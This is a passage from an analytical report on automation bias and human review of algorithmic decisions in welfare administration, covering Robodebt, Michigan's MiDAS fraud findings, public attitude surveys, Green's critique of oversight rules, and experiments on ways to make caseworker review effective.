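Other causes were unrelated to the model. Fraud teams investigated whole childminding agencies and stopped the allowances of their customers as a group. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of more than 200 such families. After news in 2013 that Bulgarian gangs were collecting Dutch benefits, politicians demanded a crackdown, and the government expected the extra anti-fraud work to pay for itself through recovered money. The Data Protection Authority also found that the tax authority had used nationality in its searches for organised fraud, and officials who thought this acceptable were unlikely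 to notice a model doing the same.

Automation bias may still have made things worse, since an official might read a flagged file more suspiciously than an identical one without a flag. Testing this would require giving officials the same files with and without flags. The parliamentary committee was investigating who was responsible for the injustice, not whether flags changed officials' judgements. Allegheny County limits this risk by withholding the score after the first decision. The investigator who visits a family never sees it, so a high score can't affect how she judges an untidy kitchen.

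### Robodebt

Centrelink, Australia's welfare agency, had long compared the income that claimants reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two didn't match, an officer investigated and could ask the employer for payslips. From 2016, the scheme later known as Robodebt removed most of that work. The software flagged the mismatch and the agency wrote to the claimant. If she didn't supply details of her fortnightly income, the software spread her annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

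A woman might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no earnings while on benefits. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, so the software treats A$1,000 as undeclared each time she claimed. As with the tenant's redundancy payment, the figure in the tax record is right, but the assumption about when she earned it is wrong.

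An officer with the payslips would have seen the problem within minutes. Under Robodebt, claimants had to find the payslips themselves, sometimes from employers they had left years earlier, and prove that the debt was wrong. Many couldn't, or assumed that the government's figure must be right, so any overreliance on a computer was typically the claimant's.

Automation bias among officials explains little of this, because in most cases no official compared the averaged figure with other evidence. Ministers and senior officials had chosen a process without that check, and the federal budget already included the expected savings. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), which called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. In 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a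 debt based on averaging alone was invalid. By then it had wrongly claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

Colleen Taylor, a Centrelink compliance officer, spotted the error and warned her superiors, and in 2017 she wrote to the head of the department. That same year Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme, so his rulings helped only the claimants in those cases.

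A smaller Australian case involved jobseekers, who can lose their benefits if they repeatedly miss appointments or other requirements. Since April 2022 the law has given officials discretion over whether to cancel a payment, but the automated process had no step in which they could use it and went on cancelling as before. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that 964 people had lost their payments in this way by July 2024. German and Spanish lawyers debate whether software may exercise discretion, whereas in this case parliament had given the discretion to humans.

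### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013. When a claimant's statements conflicted with an employer's records, the software sent the claimant a questionnaire. If she didn't reply in time, or ticked certain answers, it could find her guilty of fraud without any employee looking at the case. The penalty was four times the disputed benefits, plus interest. The agency posted many of the questionnaires to online accounts that people had stopped checking because they no longer received benefits.

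After lawsuits and criticism from federal officials, the agency re-examined the fraud findings it had made from October 2013 to August 2015. Some had come from the software alone, and employees had played some part in others.

| How the agency had found fraud | Findings re-examined | Share that was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

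Both sides of the argument about human review can cite these figures. The error rate was about half as high in cases with human involvement, but employees still failed to stop nearly 10,000 wrong accusations.

Neither conclusion is safe, because the table omits everyone whom employees cleared of fraud. Suppose that both groups started with the same mix, in which 85 of every 100 accusations were false. If employees upheld all 15 true accusations and 44% of their fraud findings were still wrong, they must have upheld about 12 false accusations and stopped the other 73. They would then have caught 86% of the false accusations, a far higher rate than almost any in the experiments. If they also cleared some people who had committed fraud, the rate must have been even higher.

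But the agency didn't assign cases at random. Employees may have received the stronger cases, such as those in which the claimant had replied. If only 44% of the accusations they received were false, they could have approved every one and produced the same table. The employees could therefore have stopped nearly all the false accusations or none of them. The agency needs to know how many accused claimants they cleared before it can credit or blame them.

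The agency's label "some human involvement" is also vague. It could mean that an employee interviewed the claimant, or only that she handled one step in the file. A reversal doesn't prove that the claimant was honest, because the agency may have had too little evidence to show intent.

Employees often had to work from poor information. An employee who opened a file might find the employer's figures, an accusation generated by the software and no reply from the claimant. She might take the lack of a reply as a sign of guilt, even though the claimant had never seen the questions. Claimants who sued also alleged that the software spread quarterly earnings evenly across the weeks of the quarter, much as Robodebt did with annual earnings. Even an employee who distrusted the software couldn't have corrected that without weekly pay records. The agency had also cut staff heavily around the time it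 introduced the system, leaving fewer people to request those records.

### Why interviews and inquiries disagree

This is partly because people are poor at reporting how much they rely on machines. Snow's practitioner denied that flags would guide her and then followed five of them. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine in the simulator afterwards endorsed the rule they had just broken. Interviews mostly record what people think they should do, and few caseworkers think they should obey the computer.

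This can't be the whole explanation, because the Douglas County transcripts don't depend on anyone's memory and contain hardly any deference either.

Inquiries also examine only disasters. Suppose 100 agencies use similar software and human review is ineffective in ten of them. Five of those ten agencies have a scandal, as does one of the other 90. An investigator who reads all six inquiry reports will find ineffective review in five (83%), although only 10% of agencies have this problem. Interviews are biased in the opposite direction. Snow found British councils reluctant to take part because journalists were already criticising their tools, so the most troubled agencies were probably the least likely to agree to interviews.

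"Deference" is also a poor description of what the inquiries found, because it implies that an official could have checked the machine and chose not to. The typical Robodebt case had no such official. The Dutch official could check the receipts but not the reason for the flag, and the law as applied gave her little room to be lenient. Caseworkers in Douglas County could consult the new report, the family's history and several colleagues, though they had only 12 minutes. Hondrich and Ruschemeier's idea of verifiability explains much of this contrast without assuming that the officials differed in character.

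In both the interviews and the inquiries, officials gave way when the machine pointed towards suspicion. In Snow's interviews the only case of deference was to a tool that showed high risk, and in Douglas County both changes of mind followed a high score. Snow quotes another practitioner who said she would never withdraw a case from investigation because of a low score. The machine also pointed towards suspicion in all three scandals. An official who clears a flagged family may have to answer for it if something goes wrong, while most of the harm from a needless investigation or a wrong debt falls on the family.

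So a caseworker can truthfully say she often overrules the software if she is thinking of cases it rated as harmless. An interviewer would learn more by asking about the last flagged person she cleared, and an auditor by counting overrides of flags separately from overrides of harmless ratings.

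## What the public, officials and rule-makers believe about human review

Legislators, ministers and agency heads, rather than caseworkers, decide which claims need a caseworker, partly according to what voters will accept. They can misjudge a machine or a human reviewer as easily as a caseworker can, and their mistakes affect every file the agency handles.

### Which decisions people will leave to a machine

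Many people are happy for a machine to do the work if a person makes the final decision. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), 289 American adults who had used AI rated tasks from everyday life and work. In written comments, they often favoured letting an AI agent do much of a task while a human stayed involved, supervised it or kept final authority. People who trusted the agent or expected it to save them money wanted more automation. But the tasks did not concern government, and someone supervising her own AI agent is in a different position from a tenant who depends on a caseworker she will never meet.

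*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) compared two representative surveys in Switzerland, of 1,514 people in early 2022 and 1,488 people in summer 2023. Respondents chose who should make seven kinds of decision, such as granting a loan, diagnosing an illness or releasing a prisoner. The table averages their answers across the seven and leaves out "don't know".

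| Who should decide | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| AI, with a human who always checks and can intervene | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| A human, with advice from AI | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| A human, without AI | 18.0% | 25.5% |

Two-thirds of the answers in 2023 still favoured some combination of human and machine, and the most popular choice was decision support. For the decisions with the most serious consequences, including whether to release a prisoner, about 40% of respondents wanted no AI at all. The prisoner decision was the only one of the seven in the survey that clearly belongs to the state.

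OpenAI launched ChatGPT between the two surveys, and Baumann and colleagues associate the change with the boom that followed. The surveys can't prove that ChatGPT caused the change, since a lot else happened in those 17 months. The second survey is also three years old, and opinion that changed so quickly may have changed again.

Two experiments were about public administration. University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens’ acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness* describes one in which 2,143 people in the UK compared systems for processing immigration visas and parking permits. People tended to find a system more acceptable when it had more human involvement, but they preferred less human input for parking permits when officials had substantial discretion. High accuracy, lower costs and a way to appeal also raised both acceptance and perceived fairness. The review *Perceptions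 of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reports Starke and Lünich's 2020 finding that people in Germany considered fully autonomous decisions illegitimate, but were more accepting of AI that supported a human decision-maker.

### A human who usually just agrees

If people want a human involved because humans correct mistakes, a reviewer who rarely examines anything should do little to reassure them. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, came close to testing this with 1,598 paid online participants in the United States. Each read about three public decisions: where to send police patrols, which pupils a school should admit, and where to settle refugees. Participants were randomly assigned to read about one of four procedures. They rated its fairness and accuracy from 1 to 7, without learning how any case turned out.

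| Procedure | Fairness | Perceived accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human always makes her own analysis and also sees the machine's | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| Human decides without a machine | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| Human usually relies on the machine and only sometimes makes her own analysis | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| Machine decides and no human can override it | 4.64 | 4.83 |

Adding a human who usually relied on the machine raised its fairness rating by 0.20 points, roughly an eighth of a standard deviation. This increase was small, but it closed most of the 0.25-point gap between the machine and a human working alone. Adding a human who always made her own analysis raised the rating by 0.56 points, about a third of a standard deviation, so participants did take into account whether the human did any work.

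The experiment doesn't quite show that people value a human who changes nothing, because even the less active official kept her discretion and sometimes analysed a case herself. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also told participants plainly how little she did, but an agency is unlikely to tell claimants this. If claimants assume that a caseworker always makes her own analysis when she usually doesn't, the agency gets credit for a procedure it doesn't use, which in this experiment would amount to 0.36 points.

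Human control can also make an algorithm more popular while making its results worse. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova had 292 online participants choose between recommendations from an algorithm and from another person for a prediction task. Participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time when they had to accept the recommendation unchanged and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust it, but their predictions were less accurate when they could adjust it. According to Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024), participants who could adjust recommendations were also more confident in their predictions. They changed the algorithm's recommendations less often than the other person's, although the two sets of recommendations were almost identical.

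The In-Mind essay *Human oversight of AI* finds the same imbalance in the wider literature, with strong evidence that adding a human makes people more willing to adopt AI but only limited evidence that the human reduces the risks. It compares a purely symbolic reviewer to the picture of a credit card that appears when someone pays with a phone, which makes the payment feel familiar but has no function.

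### What officials want to keep

Officials also seem to distinguish between tasks. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach summarise a 2021 study by Nagtegaal, who asked public employees how fair they considered different procedures. They rated human decisions fairer for complex tasks that are hard to quantify, and algorithmic decisions fairer for simpler tasks. Ratings for a combination of the two fell in between and did not differ significantly from those for a human alone.

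This roughly matches the German rule that lets software decide only where officials have no discretion. But Nagtegaal's participants rated fairness, and an official who considers software fair for simple claims may still not want it to take over the ones she handles. Officials have jobs and professional standing to protect, and in the laboratory people were less willing to use an algorithm when it replaced their own judgement. Officials may also know things about the work that the public doesn't. An agency that asks its staff where to draw the boundary therefore needs their reasons as well as their preferences, because it can check a reason such as "the software misreads redundancy payments".

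### Green's case against oversight requirements

Green's survey of 41 policy documents gives the most developed argument that rule-makers have trusted human review too much. He argues that the policies assume people can oversee algorithms, and that research shows they mostly can't. He concludes that requiring oversight makes faulty tools look safe and shifts the blame for their errors onto the staff who use them.

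Twenty of the documents, all enacted or proposed laws, restrict decisions that agencies make "solely" by automated means. Fourteen emphasise officials' discretion. The remaining seven require "meaningful" human input, which usually means that the reviewer can disagree with the algorithm, understands how it works and considers all the relevant information. Green found that policymakers defend oversight by appealing to human rights and dignity, but rarely cite evidence that it works.

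These counts don't show how common each approach is among governments. Green searched recent legislation, academic literature and news stories for documents, and deliberately included material on two controversial kinds of American risk assessment. Ten of the 14 documents that emphasise discretion concern those tools. Not all the documents assume that oversight works. According to Green, guidance that mentions the research usually warns about the limits of oversight, particularly over-reliance. A law might also require a human so that the claimant has somebody to argue with, even if that person isn't good at finding errors.

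The evidence that people are poor overseers is strong for some tasks. Green cites London police officers who judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. He also cites experiments in which people overrode good recommendations and accepted bad ones, and Bainbridge's objection that people can't properly check a machine chosen because it outperforms them.

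Green's evidence from American courts is less clear. He cites an early version of Albright's Kentucky study to show that judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score, but in the 2024 version, most of this difference came from some judges following the recommendation less often for all defendants. In Dane County, the judge did better than the tool alone would have.

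Bainbridge's objection is also weaker where the reviewer has information that the software lacks, and Green acknowledges that call workers in Allegheny County overrode many faulty scores. In-Mind, which cites both Green's article and the Allegheny study, calls the effectiveness of oversight "uncertain". That fits the evidence better than saying that people can't oversee software effectively. In-Mind also points out that rule-makers could want a human for reasons other than catching errors, such as making a decision easier to understand or contest. Green offers much less evidence on whether humans achieve those aims.

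Green supports the last step, about legitimacy and blame, mainly with cases. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion and the score came with a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green considers this circular, because there is no reason to use a score that may not change a sentence. That is a little unfair to the court, since a score can influence some sentences without settling any of them. But his main objection stands, because the court answered doubts about the tool's quality by relying on the judge's discretion, without evidence that judges could compensate for a bad score.

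The Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. Representatives of the three companies behind the system blamed its operators, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet according to Green, the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective should have investigated properly, but the chief's department chose to give him such a tool.

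These cases show that institutions can use human oversight as cover, but not how many tools agencies would have abandoned without it. The experiment by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach supports the idea that a human makes a system look fairer, but participants rated even the machine that nobody could override above the midpoint of the fairness scale. Governments also introduce faulty systems without that cover. Australia launched Robodebt after removing the officer's check, and Michigan let software make fraud findings on its own.

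Green adds that even perfect reviewers wouldn't justify some tools. If police facial recognition violates civil liberties, it still does so when reviewers correct its mistakes. This argument is about what governments should be allowed to do, so better experiments on how well people oversee machines can't settle it.

### His alternative

Green would keep both human oversight and algorithms, but he wants agencies to justify a tool in writing, and get public approval for that justification, before using it in high-stakes decisions. He would prohibit some uses outright. For the rest, the agency would assess how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Trustworthiness depends on rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness, on access to the code and training data, and on the stakes, since a tool good enough to schedule appointments may not be good enough to stop a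 benefit.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm isn't trustworthy** | Mainly or only humans, with the algorithm used only as far as rigorous research shows a benefit | Only humans |
| **Algorithm is trustworthy** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only humans, with the algorithm used only as far as rigorous research shows a benefit |

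Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants people and an algorithm to work together must test the combination. He suggests starting with laboratory experiments on ordinary people, which are quick and cheap, and then running experiments with the staff who would use the tool. The agency would also have to plan how to monitor overrides afterwards. When he wrote, he had found no policy that required agencies to test how people worked with an algorithm before adopting it.

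A democratic body or the public would then review the agency's report. Green's model for cities is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments have needed the city council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the American procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, invites comments and responds to them. Leaders who signed the justification would find it harder to blame a caseworker later.

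Under Green's scheme, whether software handles the tenant's claim depends on how the agency groups its decisions. Calculating income needs little discretion, so if the software is accurate on average and the agency reports only that average, it would get approval for a system that fails her. If the agency tested claims with irregular earnings separately, it might find the software untrustworthy for those claims and give them to caseworkers.

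The scheme also requires more evidence for algorithms than for officials. Where the evidence is unclear, Green's default is human decision-making, and nobody has to prove that the humans decide well. This makes sense if a bad algorithm does more damage than scattered human mistakes, or is harder to get rid of. The default would be harmful where caseworkers are inconsistent or prejudiced. Green responds that an agency that rejects a particular algorithm needn't leave everything as it is, because it can reform its work in other ways.

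Laboratory tests with ordinary people may predict little about how officials behave when they use a system every day for years. Public approval also gives part of the decision to people who have their own misconceptions about human review. A council might approve a weak tool because the agency promises that a caseworker will sign every decision. Green's scheme guards against this only if the council reads the evidence on what the caseworker would actually do.

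### Biases that could misplace the boundary

Of the biases, overconfidence in reviewers has the most direct evidence from people who shape rules. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) analysed policy submissions and found that they stressed the need for human review, but that few considered whether existing forms of review would suit algorithmic decisions. The EDPS lists several wrong assumptions about oversight, including that systems combining human and machine work better and that operators have the authority to decide. In the opinion piece *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), the social psychologist Spatola argues that American policymakers still treat a human in the loop as the default safeguard, citing the White House's national AI framework and state laws that require human review.

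All this evidence concerns what people wrote, which may differ from what they believe. A legislator who doubts that review works may still vote for it because it is the one safeguard a divided committee can agree on. Members of the public who took part in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment thought the procedure with the most active human was the most accurate. In-Mind reports that human involvement tends to make AI-based decisions less accurate, so the participants were probably too optimistic, although the procedures were invented and their accuracy can't be checked. A government with the same overconfidence would automate too much, because it would approve risky tools expecting caseworkers to catch the errors.

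The claim that rule-makers overreact to a single vivid scandal is mostly an inference. Interventions about AI in the Swiss parliament rose sharply during the generative AI boom, as did news coverage, while the public became more sceptical. Politicians were clearly paying attention to the same events as everyone else, but a count of interventions doesn't show that they drew the wrong conclusions. The childcare benefits scandal may have made the Dutch civil servants in Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's experiment warier of algorithms, but those civil servants were not setting policy.

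A strong reaction to a scandal can also be reasonable, because a scandal provides information, but the new rule should address what went wrong. After the Dutch scandal, requiring officials to examine every flagged file would have changed little, because they already did. Better responses were to ban the use of nationality as a sign of risk and to stop reclaiming a year's allowance over a small shortfall. In Australia, by contrast, having officers obtain payslips again would have prevented many of the wrong debts.

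Researchers have studied harsher judgement of machine errors only in other groups. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites research from 2007 in which people excused human mistakes more readily than equivalent mistakes by a machine, and participants in a study by Dietvorst and colleagues lost more confidence in a model than in themselves. A minister who shares this attitude could leave too many decisions to humans. Suppose software would get 2,000 of 100,000 claims wrong and caseworkers would get 5,000 wrong. A minister who counts each software error as three times as bad would put the software's total at 6,000 and choose the caseworkers, so 3,000 more claimants would get a wrong decision.

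It is a bias to count an error as worse simply because software made it, but a minister may be justified in giving software errors some extra weight. Software can repeat one mistake hundreds of times before anyone notices, and a claimant may find its errors harder to challenge. A minister who gives extra weight for these reasons should be able to point to those consequences, and would have to give the same weight to a human error with the same effects.

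Rule-makers can also be too impressed by machines. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support jobseekers get. According to Green, when critics raised its limitations, the service described it as only a "second opinion". The two descriptions can't both justify the system. If the algorithm is precise enough to improve on an adviser's judgement, the adviser should usually follow it. If it is only a second opinion, the service needs to show that advisers can form their own opinion first.

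### When preferring a human is no bias

People may want a human to decide their case for reasons other than a mistaken belief that humans are more accurate. In the experiment by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, beliefs about accuracy explained much of why people saw decisions as fairer when a human worked actively with a machine, but almost none of their dislike of a machine deciding alone. That dislike could be a prejudice, or it could equally reflect things people value apart from a correct result.

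Besides empathy, reasons and accountability, people expect to be able to communicate with a human decision-maker and perhaps change her mind, according to In-Mind. She can meet all of these expectations without making fewer mistakes than the software.

The Spanish idea of a reserve of humanity turns a similar view into law. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) approach it from the reviewer's side, arguing that deferring to a machine is morally troubling because it interferes with operators' autonomy and their duty to exercise human judgement in high-stakes decisions. By that standard, a caseworker who signs a refusal unread has wronged the tenant even if the refusal is correct, so the argument does not support review in which a human merely signs.

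Most of these values therefore depend on facts that a claimant can get wrong. A caseworker who doesn't know how the software calculated the income can't explain it, and persuading one who has no authority to change the result won't change it. In Detroit somebody was held to account, but not the people who had chosen the system. A useful test is whether people still want human review once they know what the reviewer actually does. If the tenant wants a hearing and learns that the reviewer has forty seconds per file and no power to phone her employer, she should lose interest in that reviewer, but she would still want the hearing that the agency isn't providing.

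People do seem to respond to such facts rather than hold a blanket prejudice against machines. In the British experiment they wanted less human input where officials had wide discretion over parking permits, perhaps because such discretion looks more like favouritism than compassion. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach describe an American study in which Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture that suggested Black residents were underrepresented in the local police. Antoniou's evaluators showed no systematic preference for human answers.

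In the earlier model, reviewer A added 168 wrong decisions per 10,000 claims when the software was wrong in only 1% of them. A claimant could know this and still prefer that she review the claim, but the people who got the extra wrong decisions might have chosen differently. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025) reports experiments with 841 participants on how people trade control over a decision against a better outcome, in financial and romantic settings. A legislator would learn more from a study that asked benefit claimants to make the same trade, with real error rates in front of them, than from one that asked whether they trust AI.

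Providing hearings may also require a smaller sacrifice than it seems, because an agency can offer them without having a human decide every claim. In the British experiment, people found systems more acceptable when they included an appeal, and *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* describes a 2024 study in which more detailed explanations made automated decisions seem fairer. A legislator who values hearings could let software pay the straightforward claims and require a caseworker to speak to anyone whose claim the software marks for refusal.

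## Tests of ways to make review effective

A remedy that only makes caseworkers more suspicious leads them to override more correct recommendations as well as more wrong ones, so a good test measures both effects. Many experimenters have measured only one, and most have tested students, online participants or members of other professions rather than caseworkers.

### Training and warnings

The AI Act's awareness duty is based on the assumption that people who know about automation bias are less prone to it. Skitka's second flight-simulator experiment gives this some support, because students who had learned about the two kinds of error followed fewer wrong directives. Telling another group only that they must check every directive made no reliable difference. Neither did adding the word "Verify" to every directive on the screen, which suggests that warning banners may not help.

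The students who had learned about the errors still followed 43% of the wrong directives. They flew immediately after the training, so the benefit might fade. Skitka measured only the two kinds of error, so it is unclear whether the warned students also ignored correct directives more often.

Longer training doesn't seem to remove automation bias among professionals. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI. Half could consult a chatbot's unaltered advice on six cases, and the other half got advice with deliberate errors in three of them. The first group scored 84.9% and the second 73.3%. All the physicians had taken the training, so the trial can't show how much the training helped.

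Warning reviewers about a particular tool may work better than lecturing them about bias. *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci, 2024), a guide for the public sector, describes emerging evidence from simulated trials that warning judges about the low accuracy of criminal risk tools can counteract some automation bias. Such a warning corrects a mistaken belief if the tool is inaccurate, but it would push judges towards aversion to an accurate tool.

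### Making reviewers answer for their decisions

People who expect to justify a decision have a reason to look at the evidence. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that students showed less automation bias when they were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

Professionals responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated trips and held some of them accountable for their performance, which made no significant difference. Looking back at the data, they found that pilots who felt accountable did better, whatever the experimenters had told them. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes the same pattern among students and commercial pilots. Those who felt accountable checked the automation more and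 made fewer errors. But conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check their instruments, in which case an agency can't make its staff check more by demanding that they feel accountable. Pilots are also responsible for their passengers' lives every working day, so an experimenter's instruction may have added little.

Accountability might also reduce selective adherence. In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat describe a repeat of their Dutch teacher experiment in which randomly selected participants are told, before deciding, that they will be held to account. The conference abstract gives the hypothesis and design but no results, so it isn't yet evidence either way.

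An agency that holds staff accountable for their reviews has to decide which errors count. Officials already expect blame if they clear a flagged person who turns out to be a fraudster, and that makes them defer to the flag. More accountability for that error alone would make them defer more. Caseworkers would need to answer equally for wrongful refusals, which usually come to light only if the claimant complains or somebody checks.

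### Explanations

An explanation should help a reviewer judge whether a recommendation is sound, but a convincing one might lead the reviewer to accept a wrong answer. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Narrative AI Advantage?* with 228 people who screened 48 real proposals for a global health competition. The screeners were 72 experts connected with the organiser, MIT Solve, and 156 members of its wider community. Each worked under two conditions, chosen at random from three: no AI, a GPT-4 recommendation to pass or fail the proposal, and such a recommendation with a written rationale.

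Screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal when they had AI advice, with or without a rationale. On objective criteria, adding a rationale made no significant difference to how often they followed the recommendation. On subjective criteria, they followed it 12 percentage points more often when it came with a rationale, and experts were no more resistant than other screeners. The rationales didn't reveal how GPT-4 had reached its recommendations, because it produced them as it does any other text, by predicting plausible words.

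Following advice more often does no harm if the advice is good. A later version of the paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that across 3,002 decisions both groups using AI screened better than people working alone, with no overall difference in quality between those given rationales and those given only recommendations. This suggests that the rationales made screeners more willing to agree without making them better at spotting mistakes. The paper also found signs that rationales may lead screeners to reject more of the promising but unconventional proposals. A trade press article, iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, went beyond these findings and reported that explanations may lead to worse decisions than recommendations alone.

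Lane and colleagues also tracked mouse clicks. Screeners who clicked more when the AI recommended failure on an objective criterion overrode the recommendation more often, especially if they had a rationale to read. Closer reading may have exposed errors, or screeners who already disagreed with the recommendation may have been looking for arguments against it.

Results from other professions are no more consistent. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a *Nature Medicine* study of primary care physicians and laypeople in which explanations sometimes did more harm than good. Ziadeh and Knoche found that evidence against a recommendation made users consider the recommendation for longer in some studies, but only added mental work in others. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* discusses research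 by the economist Alex Chan on why some people avoid explanations they could have had. Among officials, the best evidence is still the Dutch police experiment, in which one-sentence explanations had no significant effect on trust.

A benefits office applies both subjective and objective criteria. A fluent paragraph about a subjective one, such as whether the tenant had good reason to leave an earlier job, may sway a caseworker who can't easily check it. For an objective one, such as the tenant's income, a useful explanation lists the payments the software counted and links to the document behind each, so that the caseworker can check them faster.

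### Judging the file first

A caseworker who must record her own answer before she sees the software's can't simply copy it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this idea in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) with 199 online participants, using "cognitive forcing" designs that made people decide first, wait for the advice or ask to see it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but participants rated the most effective designs worst. Zerilli and colleagues expect the same trade-off among public servants.

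Reviewers who form their own view before seeing the software's advice may also reject more good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded provisional findings first agreed less with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Caseworkers in Douglas County, who also reached a view before opening the score, behaved much the same way. The method is therefore more useful when the software is often wrong.

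Assistance that supports deliberation could become more valuable over time, an effect that a single laboratory session would not show. Spatola reports from his own research that assistance that gave direct answers instead was associated with greater reliance over time, and that this reliance later made people worse at detecting even obvious errors.

If caseworkers had to work out every claim by hand before seeing the software's answer, the agency would lose most of the time the software saves. It could instead require this only for claims with irregular earnings and for a small random sample of the rest. The agency could also use the sample to measure how often caseworkers replace a correct answer with the software's wrong one.

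### Letting people adjust the result

Aversion needs a different remedy, such as letting people adjust the algorithm's forecasts. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) had people forecast students' percentile ranks on a mathematics test and choose between their own forecasts and a model's. When people had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles. In a further experiment, a limit of two percentiles was about as attractive as a limit of ten, so people seemed to want some control, however little. People who could adjust the model's forecasts also forecast more accurately, because more of them used the model.

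Sele and Chugunova's participants, by contrast, made less accurate predictions when they could adjust the recommendations. The two results are compatible, because the option to adjust helps when it leads people to use a model they would otherwise have rejected and hurts when they would have used the model anyway. Ziadeh and Knoche describe another risk, customisation bias, in which people over-trust a system because they mistakenly believe its output reflects their own input.

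Both experiments used forecasts with many possible values, and neither involved officials. The remedy doesn't fit a yes-or-no decision, and a tight limit on changes is dangerous where the software can be badly wrong. If the software has overstated the tenant's income by €2,000, a caseworker who may change the figure by at most €50 can't save her claim.

### Time and the effort of disagreeing

CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* uses case studies to support its claim that organisations are a source of automation bias, along with users and technical design. Experiments on organisational measures have given less clear-cut results.

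*Stuck on Suggestions* describes conflicting results on whether time pressure increases automation bias, and suggests that the effect depends on the task. One plausible reason is that more time per case helps only if the reviewer can use it. The Los Angeles caseworkers who had to answer from memory wouldn't have learned a forgotten rule by looking at the question for longer. An agency could measure how long a complete check takes for each type of claim, including opening the attachments, and set caseloads to allow that time.

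People also correct fewer errors when correcting them is more work. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 participants that found this. The call workers' accounts in Allegheny County are consistent with it.

An agency could let staff override the system without a written justification and promise that overrides won't count against them. Staff would then probably catch more of the system's errors but also override more of its correct recommendations, since they would need less evidence before acting. They would also lose the prompt to identify what they found, which writing a justification provides. The agency could instead require the same short entry, such as the document that supports the income figure, whether staff accept or override a recommendation. That would remove the extra paperwork for disagreeing without making it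 easier to override on a hunch.

### A second reviewer

In Skitka's experiment, adding a second person reduced neither kind of error. A possible reason is social loafing, the tendency of people to make less effort in a group. Her report cites Harkins and Szymanski (1989), who found that people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone.

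Even two diligent caseworkers help only if the rule for combining their decisions is the right one. Suppose the software gets 500 of 10,000 claims wrong, and each caseworker catches 35% of its errors and overturns 2% of its correct results. Suppose also that the two judge independently, which is optimistic because colleagues with the same training tend to miss the same errors.

| Arrangement | Software's errors missed | Errors introduced | Claims decided wrongly |
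|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| One reviewer | 325 | 190 | 515 |
| Two reviewers, either can override | 211 | 376 | 587 |
| Two reviewers, both must agree to override | 439 | 4 | 443 |

If every error counts the same, the agency should require both people to agree on an override. If a missed error is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a false override, letting either of them override is the better of the two rules. Requiring agreement also takes far less work, because the second person needs to see only the 365 files that the first wants to change. But this is the same as making a supervisor approve overrides, and the calculation assumes that the first caseworker still proposes them as readily as before.

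### Planting known errors

An agency can mix files with known errors into caseworkers' ordinary work and count how many of the errors they correct. Airport security software similarly inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags, then tells the screener whether she caught them.

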